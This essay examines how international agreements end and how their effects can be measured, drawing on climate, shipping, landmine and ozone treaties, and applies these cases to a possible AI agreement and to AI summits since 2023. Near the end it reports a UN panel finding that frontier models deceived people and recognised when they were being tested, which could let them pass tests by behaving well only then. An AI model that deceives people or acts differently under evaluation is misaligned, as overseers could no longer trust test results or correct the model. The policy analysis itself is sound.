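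President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Because of the three-year wait, he could not give notice until November 2019, and the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again after 107 days outside the agreement. The second exit was faster because the wait was already over. Trump's government gave notice on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

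The waiting period restarts when a state rejoins. If a new president accepted the agreement in January 2029, the United States could not leave again before February 2033, a month after the following inauguration. A waiting period therefore lets other governments rely on an American promise for about one presidential term.

Rejoining the Paris Agreement may be harder next time, because the United States is also leaving the 1992 climate convention, and only parties to the convention can join the agreement. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the convention and the UN's scientific panel on climate change, according to World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The government gave formal notice on 27 February. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the effective date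 as 27 February 2027, so the United States is still a party in December 2026. It did not, however, send a delegation to COP30 in 2025. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls the exit unprecedented.

Lawyers disagree about how a later president could return. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers the withdrawal unlawful, said it would be nearly impossible to win a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. But the group thinks a president could re-enter without one, presumably because the Senate's 1992 approval still stands.

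### Whether other states followed

No state other than the United States has left the Paris Agreement, according to Finke's survey of July 2026. Nicaragua and Syria joined in the months after Trump first announced that the United States would leave. Argentina's government recalled its negotiators from COP29 in 2024 and talked of leaving, but it stayed. The head of the UN climate secretariat described all other nations as "stepping forward together" in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (UN Climate Change, 2026).

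Other governments' continued membership in the Paris Agreement is weak evidence that their policies have not changed, because staying in requires very little of them. Many governments were late with the pledges due in February 2025, but the deadline fell only two weeks after the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, too soon for the notice to explain most of the delay. The American exits did more definite harm to climate finance. In 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion that it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, and other donors would have to give more to keep the total from falling.

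In 2017 and again in early 2025, the United States let other governments continue without it, but later in 2025 it tried to stop them.

### The shipping vote of October 2025

Ships produce about 3% of human greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drafted a Net-Zero Framework to cut them. Each ship would have to lower its emissions per unit of energy, and would pay if it missed either of two targets. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* gives the charges as $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions above the more lenient one. The money, an estimated $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

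The United States could not protect its shipowners just by staying out of the framework. It would have become part of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, whose members also apply its rules to ships from countries outside it. A ship that broke the rules would lose the certificate it needs for insurance and bank loans. Because the framework would have been hard to escape, the American government had a strong reason to prevent its adoption.

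In April 2025, 63 states voted to approve the draft, 16 voted against and 24 abstained. In the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that August, four members of Trump's cabinet called the draft a global carbon tax on Americans and warned that they would "not hesitate to retaliate". Shortly before the final vote in October, the US government threatened supporters with visa restrictions on their crews, extra port fees and sanctions on their officials. Delegates from one Pacific island state told Dialogue Earth that senior American officials had pressed several Pacific governments to change sides.

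On 17 October, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Kenya had approved the draft in April but voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

Threats of this kind can be small and still work because each state votes alone. Suppose adoption is worth $50 million to a small island state, but its vote has only a 2% chance of deciding the result. A yes vote is then worth $1 million to the state, so a threat that it expects would cost it $2 million is enough to change its vote. If every supporter reasons this way, the framework fails, although each would have been better off if all had resisted.

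The IMO's rules gave the United States a second target. States with more than half of the world's registered shipping tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year*. A few countries, such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, register a very large share of the world's ships. Anita Mäkinen, a Finnish negotiator, said American lobbying had focused on these "big flag states" and on small islands.

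Pressure probably decided some governments' votes, but it does not explain every vote. The delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea worried that higher shipping costs would raise food prices, and they wanted to know how the fund would share its money. Researchers at University College London estimated that transport costs for world trade could rise by about 5% in 2028 and by at least 20% by 2035. These worries were reasonable, and the framework's supporters had not answered them. China, the largest of the states that changed their votes, could also ignore American threats much more easily than a small island could.

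The supporters did not regain the majority they had in April 2025. According to Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*, observers thought by May 2026 that slightly more than half of the voting states still wanted the framework, but adoption requires two-thirds. The American government said it "will not tolerate" a fund that spends carbon revenue on cutting the industry's emissions, in a diplomatic cable described in E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the draft remained largely intact after another round of talks in September.

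At the next meeting, which ended on 4 December 2026, governments did not hold the postponed vote but agreed on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline sets no numbers and starts with a single target, which would later split into two. Shipowners that miss the target could invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, instead of paying a penalty into the fund. Iraq and Saudi Arabia were among the states that proposed this option, under which small island states could easily get nothing.

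The rules would now enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reported that talks in April 2027 will deal only with the new text. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote would make it harder to agree later on the detailed rules for applying the measures. He may be right, since a narrow victory could have collapsed if the large flag states had objected. But most countries, including China, still supported the main parts of the original design, and the opponents won a weaker text without having to outvote them.

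### A treaty the great powers did not join

Canada led a group of states that banned anti-personnel landmines without waiting for the great powers. UN talks that required consensus had produced only weak restrictions by 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes, but the group refused and finished the treaty without the United States. In December 1997, 122 states signed. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined.

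The parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. About fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen did. The ban also had some influence on states outside it. In 2014 the United States promised to follow most of its terms everywhere except Korea, but that promise was easy to reverse. Trump cancelled it in 2020. Biden restored it in 2022, then in 2024 approved a shipment of mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban.

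The treaty held for a quarter of a century because most members did not need mines. A state that gave them up lost little even if a distant power kept them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed this for Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five had left by the end of February 2026, though Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, so they probably had doubts from the start.

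The treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a state that is at war when the six months end must remain a party until the war is over. The five governments could leave because they were not at war. Ukraine could not, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A rule that prevents withdrawal during a war can lead a state to breach the treaty, and it gives neighbours that fear war a reason to leave early.

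### How an agreement to limit AI might end

An AI agreement would need an exit for a country whose rivals are catching up, and a way to relax the limits if developers learn to build powerful AI safely. Finke surveyed eight arrangements covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and none includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

He considers a cap on training compute agreed by NATO's members and China, with some weaker but capable states outside. He then rates several conditions for raising the cap. "Accuracy" means that a condition is met only when the danger has really fallen.

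| Governments relax or leave the agreement when | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom left to states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparation have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

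In judging conditions for lifting the cap, Finke puts accuracy first and the freedom of states second. The most accurate condition is progress in safety, but researchers do not agree on how much would be enough. He therefore recommends starting the cap at once and setting the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. The Vienna Convention on ozone also left the hardest decision for later, but it postponed the limits themselves.

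A state could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has enough chips to train a model at the capped level and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free of the cap before that country can overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free of the cap at about the time the data centre was ready. Four months' notice would be short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

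A member that simply wants to race could use the same clause. It could build data centres while still obeying the cap, give notice, and start training a larger model four months later. In the version of Gan's model where the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the other members would have time to respond, but they would not if restarting took six months. A longer notice period would protect them better but would leave every member more exposed to the outsider. It might also tempt a worried government to cheat instead, which would give the others no warning. Finke also accepts that faster construction would make four months too long, so governments might do better to tie the notice period to the fastest known building time.

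He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. That treaty is weak support, because it allowed any party to end it with two years' notice, and Japan did so in 1934. A treaty with no exit might also fail to attract the states whose membership matters most. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that states that expect to grow stronger will often demand an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before they join. Both the United States and China could expect to grow stronger in AI.

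If the cap ends after five years unless everyone renews it, any government could end it by rejecting whatever conditions the organisation proposes. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators avoided this problem by making their last cut take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI agreement could likewise keep the cap in place until most members, including the leading AI powers, agreed to raise it.

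### What lets the remaining members carry on

A treaty normally stays in force when a party leaves, even if membership falls below the number it needed to take effect. But the coalition can survive the exit only if its aim is still worth pursuing without the state that left. In the ten-state example, if one state leaves and the other nine keep cutting, each of the nine still gains 9.5. In the version with expensive cuts, a single exit ends all the cutting.

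The coalition also has to stop other countries from following. A trade penalty can do this, and it may be credible against a small country. Members have to expect retaliation if they penalize the United States, and they will hold out only if they have agreed beforehand to share the cost. The supporters of the shipping framework had no such agreement, so each government faced the American threats alone.

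Members are less vulnerable when they can act without a vote that outsiders can block. Since 2024, the EU has charged ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports, and it can continue while the IMO negotiates. Shipowners would prefer one global price, so they have a reason to press other governments for a deal.

How quickly the harm arrives also matters. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, its extra emissions would worsen the problem over decades, so the other parties had no urgent reason to abandon their own policies. Russia's neighbours felt they could not wait, and gave up the landmine ban. If a leading power left an agreement to limit the strongest AI models, the other members might likewise have only months to react, though they could more easily keep rules against terrorist misuse.

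## Measuring whether an agreement changed what states did

Compliance alone does not show that the Kyoto Protocol changed what states did. In 2016 Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part in its first round of targets had met them, although nine needed credits or allowances from abroad. But Russia met its target because its economy had collapsed before the protocol existed, and the count excludes Canada, which was going to miss its target and had withdrawn.

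A state complies with an agreement if it does what it promised. The agreement's effect is the difference between what the state did and what it would have done without the agreement (the counterfactual). A state that promises to keep its emissions below a level it would never have reached complies fully without changing what it does. A state that promises a 30% cut, makes a 20% cut, and would otherwise have made none has broken its promise, but the agreement has had a large effect.

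### Why good compliance can mean little

In the 1990s several scholars argued that treaties rarely need penalties, because states nearly always keep them. They thought most breaches came from vague wording, lack of means or economic shocks, which advice and aid could fix. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that governments choose which treaties to make, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They imagined a school board member who cuts the music budget and then counts the orchestra's mistakes. A low count could mean that the cuts did no harm or that the orchestra switched to easier pieces.

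They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty, and each can punish cheating by suspending the treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating leads to a two-period suspension. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent suspension can support a cut of only about 37%. Governments unwilling to punish each other will therefore sign shallow treaties and keep them, and an observer who looks only at compliance will conclude that punishment is unnecessary.

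Trade fits this argument well. When governments agreed to deeper tariff cuts in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation. Arms control fits it less well. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that several treaties from the end of the Cold War made large cuts without penalties. They doubted that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and its earlier behaviour was a poor guide to how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties. The objection is fair, but it also means that nobody can use these treaties to show that penalties were needed.

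### Comparing members with non-members

Researchers can't observe what states would have done without a treaty, so they estimate it, usually from what happened before the treaty or in countries that stayed out. In an invented example, two groups of countries each emit 100 units in the year a treaty begins, and only one group joins.

| | Five years before | Year the treaty began | Five years after |
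|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 106 | 100 | 92 |
| Non-members | 96 | 100 | 104 |

Members' emissions fell by 8 after the treaty began, while non-members' emissions rose by 4 over the same years. If members' emissions would also have risen by 4 without the treaty, it reduced them by 12 rather than 8.

However, the two groups' emissions were already diverging. In the five years before the treaty, members' emissions fell by 6 units while non-members' rose by 4, a difference of 10. If those trends would have continued without the treaty, it accounts for only 2 of the 12 units. Even those 2 could be the result of factories moving from members to non-members. Moving factories that emit 1 unit would lower members' total by 1 and raise non-members' by 1 without changing the world's emissions.

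The same table is therefore consistent with an effect of 12 or of zero. The main difficulty is selection, since the countries that join a treaty are often those that were already cutting emissions. One remedy is to compare each member with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted mix of non-members whose combined emissions closely followed the member's before the treaty. Another is to find something that made countries more likely to join but did not otherwise affect their emissions. Both methods are useful, but each rests on an assumption that nobody can fully test.

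Neither method works when nearly every country joins. Researchers can instead extend the earlier trend and check whether later outcomes differ from it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used this approach on the tobacco treaty of 2003. Researchers already had good evidence that the policies in the treaty, such as higher tobacco taxes, reduce smoking, but nobody had used these methods to test whether adopting the treaty did. Cigarette consumption was already falling worldwide, and the study found no significant change in the rate of decline after the treaty was adopted.

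### A world without the Montreal Protocol

According to UNEP, world consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million weighted tonnes in 1986 to about 35,000 in 2006. Atmospheric scientists have estimated the effect of this decline by modelling a world in which it never happened.

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues assumed that, without the Montreal Protocol, production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. CFCs also trap heat, and in 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated that continued growth would have added about 2.5°C to global warming by the end of this century. About 1.7°C of this would have come from the gases themselves, and 0.8°C from stronger ultraviolet light damaging plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon dioxide. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*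 credits the ozone treaties with preventing 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it in the United States alone by 2100. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) also credits the protocol with delaying climate tipping points.

These results depend heavily on the assumed growth in production. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be ten times its 1987 level, whereas at 1% it would be about double. The models also assume that no government or company would have reacted while most of the ozone layer disappeared. The results are good estimates of what the world gained by giving up CFCs, but the treaty deserves credit only for the gains from cuts that governments would not have made without it.

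Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argued that the Montreal Protocol accounted for little of the cut in CFC emissions in the first few years. They compared how much countries cut these emissions in the late 1980s. If each government considers only its own benefit, richer countries should cut more, because they can afford more protection and tend to value it more. They found this pattern and concluded that the cuts were consistent with states acting alone. Downs and colleagues cited an earlier version of this work when they described the protocol as a shallow treaty, and noted that most of the cuts came before ratification. They also quoted Barrett's judgement that the protocol may not have done much better than no cooperation at all.

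Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emissions figures were estimates made by filling in missing values, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what governments reported to UNEP. The method of filling the gaps also seems to have created a link between income and cuts. The straight-line relationship disappeared with the UNEP figures. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, answered that they had used the right data because policymakers at the time were responding to those figures. This might justify using the figures to study what governments believed, but it is a poor reason to use them to measure how much governments cut emissions.

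Even with perfect data, the test could not show whether the treaty changed what states did. Richer countries might also cut more under an effective treaty. A company that expects a treaty to limit its product may cut back before ratification, so an early cut can still be an effect of the treaty. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions paths with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol did have an effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, found that free riding did not explain governments' decisions on whether to ratify. That result is consistent with a treaty whose trade bans penalized non-members, but also with one that cost little to join.

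The dispute concerns only the first few years, before the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced the original requirement to halve CFCs with a complete phase-out. The protocol probably affected China and India, which held out for funding before they joined, more than it affected the United States. Some companies still found it profitable to produce CFC-11 illegally after 2012, long after substitutes had become common, which also suggests that the ban still mattered. The protocol's overall effect was probably large, but smaller than models of a world without it imply.

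### What Kyoto changed at home and abroad

Studies of the Kyoto Protocol can compare countries that had emissions targets with the many that did not. In 2019 Nada Maamoun built synthetic versions of the countries with targets from data on countries without them, and estimated that the protocol had lowered emissions in the countries with targets by about 7%. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler had used the same method in 2017 and found very little evidence of an effect among the major emitters. The results depend heavily on the choice of comparison countries, because no mix of other countries closely resembles Germany or Japan.

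In 2012 the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr asked whether Kyoto had reduced emissions or only moved them to other countries. They compared the domestic emissions of 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 with their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything a country's people consume, including imports. If a country closes a steel mill and buys the same steel from abroad, its domestic emissions fall, but its footprint stays the same or rises.

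Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with Kyoto targets cut domestic emissions by about 7%, but their carbon footprints, which include emissions from producing imported goods, did not fall. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on total world emissions. In a later study of trade between pairs of countries, they found that the protocol increased the emissions imported from countries without targets by about 8%.

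To deal with selection, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would ratify Kyoto. The court has no influence on emissions, but a government that favours international law may also favour green policies, so the method may not remove all of the selection. Their first study also ended in 2007, a year before the targets applied, when few companies faced a serious carbon price. China's exports boomed after it joined the WTO at the end of 2001, just before many countries ratified Kyoto, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Comparing importers with and without targets removes some of the WTO effect, since the United States, which did not ratify, also bought more from China, but it probably doesn't remove all of it.

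The Kyoto Protocol may well have reduced emissions within its members by several percent, but there is no good evidence that it reduced world emissions. Countries with targets produced little more than a quarter of the world total. Even if they cut their emissions by 7% and no production moved to other countries, the world total would fall by less than 2%.

### How much credit the Paris Agreement can take

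UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments fulfil their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group, estimates 2.7°C and 2.6°C respectively in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). It expects 2.1°C if governments also meet their long-term targets, which mostly aim for net-zero emissions around mid-century.

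Fulfilling the pledges would therefore improve only slightly on what governments are already doing. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that it would cut emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path, on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, would require a 45% cut.

Small changes in these projections are also weak evidence of changes in policy. UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in a single year, but the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and projected that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C.

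Projected warming under current policies has fallen much more since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, by about 1°C, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since. At the earlier growth rate, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher than the actual 58.4 billion.

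Nobody knows how much of this to credit to the agreement. Almost every country joined, so researchers have no useful group of non-members to compare with members. According to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But German subsidies and Chinese factories had made solar panels much cheaper before 2015, and China's economy was shifting away from heavy industry. A projection made in 2015 that left out these changes would have been too high even if the Paris conference had failed.

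The Paris Agreement's influence is easier to see in particular decisions. In 2019, Britain adopted a net-zero target that its official advisers had recommended partly as a way to honour the agreement. Campaigners have also used the agreement in court to challenge weak national policies. These cases show that it changed some decisions, but not how much it reduced warming.

The agreement's cycle of new pledges is harder to credit for the lower projections. Climate Action Tracker estimates that collective progress has stalled for five years, while governments were supposed to be strengthening their pledges. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. The Paris Agreement probably contributed to the lower projections, but cheap technology and slower growth in heavy industry may well have contributed more.

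### Coal and methane

Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2017. Its members promise to end coal power, except at plants that capture their carbon. In 2019 Jessica Jewell and colleagues estimated that members' pledges to close plants early would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world's existing coal plants were on course to emit 150 times as much. Members mined and burned less coal than other countries and had older power stations. They were richer and had more transparent governments.

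Even those closures were not all the alliance's doing. Britain had announced its exit from coal in 2015, and coal's share of British electricity had fallen from about 40% in 2012 to 7% in the year the alliance began. Germany joined in 2019, after a national commission had proposed an end date for coal.

The alliance could still matter if it draws in countries that would find coal harder to give up. South Korea, which has a large and fairly young coal fleet, joined in 2025 and will be a much better test than Britain. Researchers can compare the schedule it had for closing its plants before it joined with the one it has afterwards. In a 2023 modelling study, Stephen Bi, Nico Bauer and Jewell put the chance that every country joins at below 5% under current policies. They also found that coal no longer burned in members' power stations could go to other industries, which the promise does not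 cover.

The United States and the EU launched the Global Methane Pledge in 2021, and about 160 countries have joined, though China, India and Russia have not. Members aim to collectively cut methane emissions from human activity by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030. The pledge does not divide this cut among them, so no individual country can break its promise, and evaluators can't use compliance to judge whether the pledge changed what a country did.

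In 2025 UNEP projected that methane emissions would rise by about 5% between 2020 and 2030 under existing laws, or fall by about 8% if governments carried out their plans. The projected increase was smaller than in earlier forecasts. UNEP attributed this partly to new waste rules in Europe and North America and partly to slower growth in the natural gas market, which has little to do with the pledge.

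Satellites now provide a more direct test. UNEP uses them to find large methane leaks and alerts the government or company responsible. Its 2025 report found that only about 12% of alerts had received a response, up from 1% a year earlier. An unanswered alert is fairly good evidence that the methane pledge has not changed much at that site, though a response doesn't mean the leak was repaired.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

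In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first review of all quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies. Only about 82 of these reported enough detail for their results to be combined, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier.

The review found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but it found no significant intended effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Some countries did worse after joining. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit while expecting few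 consequences if they ignore them.

Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Enforcement here means that some authority can impose a specific sanction, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because a country can punish a trading partner itself by raising tariffs.

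Smaller negotiations also tended to produce better results. Effects looked larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks negotiations may change what governments do, because they bring officials together and attract attention. Alternatively, governments may tend to sign when they are about to act anyway, which would be the selection problem again.

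To average studies of subjects as different as pollution and child labour, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was, so a tiny change in a large dataset can score higher than a big change in a small one. A treaty may also have had an effect that a study failed to detect, especially if nearly every country joined it.

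Governments may also reserve enforcement for promises they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement would be a sign of commitment as well as a cause of compliance. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that new treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". That goes too far, because an evaluation of the Vienna Convention in 1986 would have found no effect on CFC production, yet the convention led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

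### Measures to choose before an AI agreement begins

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be a poor way to evaluate an AI agreement. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 2% without an effective agreement and 1% with one. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be 82% if the agreement did nothing and 90% if it halved the danger. After ten such years, someone who started with even odds that the agreement worked should raise that estimate only to about 53%. Governments would need to measure the steps meant to reduce the danger, and to record what developers were doing before the agreement was signed.

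| What to count | What to record before the agreement starts | What could make the count misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests completed before release | Tests each developer already runs | Developers add easy tests that their models will pass |
| Serious incidents reported | Past incidents and how developers found them | More reports can mean more danger or more honesty |
| Releases delayed or changed because of a test | Planned release dates and features | Developers announce early dates and then claim a delay |
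| The largest training runs worldwide | Known runs inside and outside the coalition | Work moves to countries or companies that have not signed |

Counting completed tests would mostly measure compliance, since a developer that already tests its models could sign the agreement and change nothing. A delayed release is better evidence of an effect, provided the developer gave an independent body its schedule before testing began. The evaluator would also need to know the reason for the delay, since a release can be late for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a chip shortage.

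Incident reports need a separate check, because they can increase even when AI has not become more dangerous. Suppose developers report 20 serious incidents in the year before an agreement and 60 in the year after. Auditors could look for incidents themselves and see how many of them developers had reported. If auditors find 50 in the second year and developers had reported 30 of those, developers are probably reporting about 60% of incidents. That puts the total at about 100. If a similar check in the first year suggests that developers reported only 20%, the total was about 100 then too, and the increase came from better reporting. This method works only if the incidents that auditors find are typical, and developers may be much better at hiding the worst ones.

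Evaluators would also have to look outside the coalition, as Aichele and Felbermayr did with imports. If members train fewer of the largest models while outsiders train more, a count limited to members will exaggerate the benefit. Health Policy Watch notes that the climate treaties do not require governments to report their armed forces' emissions, which studies put at about 5.5% of the world's total. An AI agreement that also exempted military work could miss some of the most dangerous systems.

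Governments should also agree beforehand on what would count as failure. If, after two years, no member has delayed or changed a release, every model may have been safe, or the tests may have been so easy that dangerous models passed. To find out which, outside experts could give the testers a few models with known dangerous abilities, without telling them, and see how many they catch. If the testers miss most of them, a complete testing record is very little evidence that the released models were safe.

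## What governments have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, governments have held four summits on AI, linked their testing institutes in a network, created a UN scientific panel and opened one binding treaty for signature. None of these measures sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who held back | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
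| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Understand and manage the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Cooperate on testing and work out when risks become severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and the United Kingdom | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
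| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary projects |

Bletchley is still the only summit at which the United States and China both signed a text mainly about the dangers of frontier AI. The signatories recognised an "urgent need" to manage these dangers together, Dawn reported. Quartz lists two other results: a deal to test companies' models before release and a plan for an expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel. China was not part of the testing deal.

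In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them. The tests depended on the companies' cooperation, and neither institute could block a release. The expert panel, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its first full report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies (later 20) promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own level. In the UK government's press release, a South Korean minister said that 27 nations and the EU had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance. Those governments agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit nine months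 later.

The Paris text had no such thresholds. The hosts had broadened the agenda beyond safety to include jobs, energy use and access to AI. The British government refused to sign partly because it thought the text contained too little about national security. The American objection was closer to the opposite, since Vice President Vance warned at the summit against too much regulation.

The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which required very little of its signatories. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, see growing international engagement in the Paris and Delhi summits. But Global Partners Digital, which campaigns on digital rights, found the Delhi discussions so fragmented that it was hard to build a broad coalition around any one aim (*The AI Governance Void*, 2026).

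The summits attracted more signatories as their promises became vaguer, as one would expect when every government has to accept the text. The change of American government in 2025 also contributed to the vagueness, because the new administration was unlikely to sign a text with strong language on safety.

### The institutions that governments created

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run the same tests on the same models to find out where their methods produce different results. This work is necessary because two governments cannot enforce a common limit if their testers disagree.

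In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dropping the word "safety" probably made it easier for the American government to stay in the network. The network has no power over companies or its members, and China does not belong to it.

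The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, to report on the evidence without recommending policy. When the Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In June the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, with or without a malicious user, Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that tests had shown frontier models deceiving people and recognising when they were being tested. The second finding is a problem for any agreement that relies on tests, because a model could pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

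The panel's preliminary report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, most of them voluntary and adopted by companies. The meeting produced a proposal, called "Dialogue of Dialogues", to connect existing efforts. Costa Rica suggested that governments agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House considers this achievable because it is technical, but does not expect the UN process to constrain the United States or China.

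Costa Rica's idea deserves more attention than it got. If one country counts every attempted break-in by an AI system as a serious incident and another counts only those that cause damage, nobody can tell from their combined reports whether AI is getting more dangerous.

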